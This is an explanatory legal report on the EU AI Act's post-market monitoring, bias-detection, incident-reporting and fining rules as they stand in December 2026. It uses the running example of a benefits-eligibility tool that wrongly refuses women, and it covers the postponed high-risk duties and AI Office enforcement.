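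The company can sometimes detect a problem that no single customer can. At a small agency with 100 eligible women a month, successful appeals would rise from about one a month to two or three, which could easily be chance. If 20 such agencies had the same problem and sent their figures to the company, the total would rise from 20 to 50, which is much less likely to be chance.

An agency can also delete logs too early. If it kept them for only six months, it would have deleted the records from March by the time the first appeals succeeded in November. The Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is a good argument for keeping the logs longer here, but the only figure it gives is six months.

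Finally, the company and the agency may disagree about whether a serious incident has happened. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in unemployment benefits, so the higher error rate could breach fundamental rights law if it has no lawful justification, but a court might take years to decide that. Each wrong refusal also looks like an ordinary mistake, just as a missed sepsis case does. The reporting deadline is unclear too, because the 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the agency's knowledge counts, a ten-day delay in telling the company would leave it only five days to report.

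### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The agency can compare women with men without special permission, because EU data protection law doesn't treat sex as a special category of data. Ethnic origin, religion and health are special categories, and organisations generally need a specific legal basis to use such data. For bias detection, the original AI Act gave such a basis only to providers of high-risk systems. In 2026 the European Union added Article 4a, which already applies and extends this basis to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI.

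This helps narrow the gap between the company and the agency, since the agency can now check for ethnic bias itself. To use sensitive data for this, the agency must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access, record its reasons, and delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

The agency also may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else. The company therefore cannot receive a file listing each applicant's ethnic origin, even to investigate a fault in its own tool. The agency can probably send group totals, such as the number of wrong refusals in each group, as long as they do not identify anyone. Totals would show a difference in error rates, but the company might need individual records to find the cause.

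Article 4a gives deployers a permission but imposes no duty on them, so an agency that never checks for ethnic bias does not break it. Its effect on monitoring therefore depends on whether providers ask for such checks in their instructions.

### What applies in December 2026

The new regulation postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems, set the requirements for them, and contain most duties of providers and deployers, including those in Article 26. These sections will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to safety components of products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that technical standards and guidance were late and that countries had been slow to set up their regulators.

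Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, so they have no systems to cover until Article 6, the postponed rule that defines which systems are high-risk, applies. The two articles themselves are in Chapter IX, which lawmakers did not postpone. Read literally, they have applied since 2 August 2026, the date that a website reproducing the law gives on its page for the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. Article 72 also requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, using a plan that is part of documentation they do not yet have to write.

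Article 111, the rule on older systems, leads to the same result. It excludes high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed sections start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells a hiring tool in December 2026 therefore has no current duty under Articles 26, 72 or 73. This conclusion comes from reading the articles together, because the regulation's explanatory recitals do not directly address when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply.

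Some related duties do apply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents (see the section on chat models). Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned the supply of certain systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider of a general image generator can avoid the ban by having reasonable safeguards, including ways to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. In practice, a company that hosts an image generator will probably have to monitor how people use it. Data protection, discrimination and medical device laws also still apply to AI.

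### How the Act treats older systems

According to the regulation's recitals, the exemption for older systems covers a "type and model" of system, not just individual copies. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can sell the same design to a hundred new employers in 2030 without taking on the high-risk duties.

| System | When the high-risk duties start |
|---|---|
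| Hiring tool first sold on or after 2 December 2027 | At once |
| Hiring tool for private employers, first sold earlier, design unchanged | Never, under the current text |
| The same tool after a significant design change | When the change is made, but not before 2 December 2027 |
| Benefits tool for public authorities, first sold earlier | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI safety component of a medical device, first sold on or after 2 August 2028 | At once |

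This creates a poor incentive, because a bank that leaves its old model alone stays exempt, but retraining the model to correct drift might be a "significant" change that brings it under the Act. Retraining with the same inputs and methods may not count as a change of design, but the regulation doesn't settle this. The exemption has a practical justification, since providers of old systems may no longer have the records that the Act requires. Applying only the monitoring duties to old systems would have avoided much of that problem.

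### A binding template becomes guidance

The original Article 72 required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, including a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The Commission apparently did not do so by then, and in July lawmakers removed this requirement. The Commission must now publish guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. A page on *Article 72* of the EU AI Act shows the new and old versions one after the other.

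The guidance will not bind providers, and the recitals call the template "voluntary". Article 72(4) is less clear. It lets financial institutions and makers of regulated products add the necessary monitoring to their existing systems "using the template", a phrase lawmakers left unchanged when they made the template optional. If the Commission meets its deadline, providers of new systems for the listed uses will have three months to adapt their plans.

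The European Union justified the change by arguing that providers need flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation, and that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary. The variety of high-risk systems supports this argument. Labels for an exam-marking tool may arrive within weeks, when teachers re-mark a sample, while those for a credit model may take years. A single rule on monitoring frequency or thresholds would not suit both. The Commission can also update guidance more easily than a binding act as methods improve.

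A fixed template has different advantages. Small companies would know what to write, and agencies that buy from several suppliers could compare the suppliers' plans. Regulators could identify a missing element without having to argue that it was necessary. In the benefits example, if the template had required an entry for "results by group", the company would have had to decide before sale whether to compare women with men.

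These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a template could require every provider to state its measures, groups, thresholds, frequency and data sources, and who responds to an alarm, without prescribing the answers. Providers could still fill it in badly, as some US agencies' inventories show, but an empty or vague answer would give a regulator something specific to challenge. The Commission can still ask these questions in its voluntary template, although ignoring them would not in itself break the law.

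### Standards and incident guidance

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This could matter for monitoring, because the Act makes the monitoring system part of the provider's quality management. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption by itself.

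In July 2026 lawmakers described the standards as delayed and told the Commission to ensure that the standards and other guidance are ready in time. They also told it to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product safety law. Without standards, providers have to work out for themselves what duties such as "actively and systematically" collecting data require.

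Guidance on serious incidents is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident, what each organisation has to do, and how the duty relates to reporting under other EU laws. Companies could comment until 7 November 2025, and a final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission had apparently not published the final version by early December.

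The guidance matters because industry has widely criticised the definition of a serious incident for its vague or undefined terms (DLA Piper, 2025). For example, providers need to know how indirect a link to harm can be and still require a report. Doubts about reporting extend beyond high-risk systems. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

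### How a regulator could fine a failure to monitor

Article 99(4) lists the duties whose breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes Article 26, so a deployer that fails to monitor can face this fine directly. It does not include Article 72 or 73, but a regulator can reach a provider's failure to monitor by another route:

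1. Article 99(4) names the provider's duties under Article 16.
2. Article 16 requires the provider to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17.
3. Article 17 says that this system must include setting up, implementing and maintaining the monitoring that Article 72 requires.

A provider breaks Article 16 if it has no monitoring system, or has documented one but does not run it. A provider with no written monitoring plan also breaks Article 16, because that article requires the system to comply with Article 11, which requires complete technical documentation, including the plan.

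A fine is less certain for a single late incident report. Article 17 requires "procedures" for reporting, and a company could argue that it had good procedures and made one mistake. Article 99(1) requires countries to set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so they can penalise the late report itself. Whether a late report leads to a fine, and how large the fine is, may therefore depend on the country.

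The maximum also depends on the company's size. For a large provider with a turnover of €2 billion, it is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies, so one with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €600,000. When setting a fine, regulators must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate, and whether the company reported it.

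Public bodies may escape fines, because each country decides how far its regulators can fine them, but regulators can still order them to take corrective action. In the benefits example, the agency caused the fault and held the data that would have revealed it, but it might not be fined for failing to check. The company could be fined even though it never received the appeal results, and its best defence would be a record of asking for them.

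### When the AI Office is the enforcer

The Commission's AI Office will enforce the rules for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It will also enforce them for systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same corporate group, with exceptions that include regulated products, critical infrastructure and systems provided by financial institutions.

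If an AI developer built the benefits tool on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while the national regulator would still supervise the benefits agency. If the tool failed, the two regulators would handle different parts of the case, although the Act requires them to cooperate.

| | National regulator | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for breaking Article 72 or 73 | Through Article 16, or under national law | Direct, for any applicable provision of the Act |
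| Maximum under Article 99(4) | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The same |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | Depends on national law | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Incident reports | The regulator where the incident happened | The AI Office, which informs the regulator in the provider's home country |

The AI Office can fine a provider for one late incident report without showing a fault in the provider's quality management. It can also inspect premises, order a company to keep data, and make a company's promises legally binding. For example, if a company promised to compare error rates for women and men every month and then stopped, the AI Office could reopen the case and fine it.

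In 2026 the Commission was still working on the procedure for such cases (Future of Life Institute, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). The AI Office will also need enough staff. The regulation requires it to have adequate resources, but the amount is decided in the EU's budget process.

### Scope, detail and enforceability

The three main duties differ in their exceptions as well as in their content.

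| | Article 26: deployers | Article 72: providers | Article 73: incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | High-risk systems in use; banks comply through financial governance rules | High-risk systems throughout their life; sensitive police data excluded | Serious incidents only; for medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights law |
| Detail | Follow the provider's instructions; no set frequency | A written plan; the provider chooses measures, thresholds and frequency | Exact deadlines, but a vague definition |
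| Enforceability | Direct fines, except perhaps for public bodies | Fines through Article 16, or directly by the AI Office | Fines depend partly on national law, or come directly from the AI Office |

The exception for medical devices avoids duplicate reports, because manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under device law. The exception for banks matters more for drift. A bank that buys a loan model meets its monitoring duty under Article 26 by following existing EU rules on banks' internal governance, and its financial regulator normally checks compliance. A bank that develops its own model is also the provider, so it still needs a monitoring system under Article 72.

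Regulators will be able to inspect a provider's documents and its training, validation and testing data, and to request logs that the provider controls. They can then easily establish that a plan exists and that the tool worked before sale. To find out whether the benefits tool still worked in November 2028, a regulator would also need the agency's appeal results. The agency would have to cooperate with a request for them, but the regulator would first need a reason to make one.
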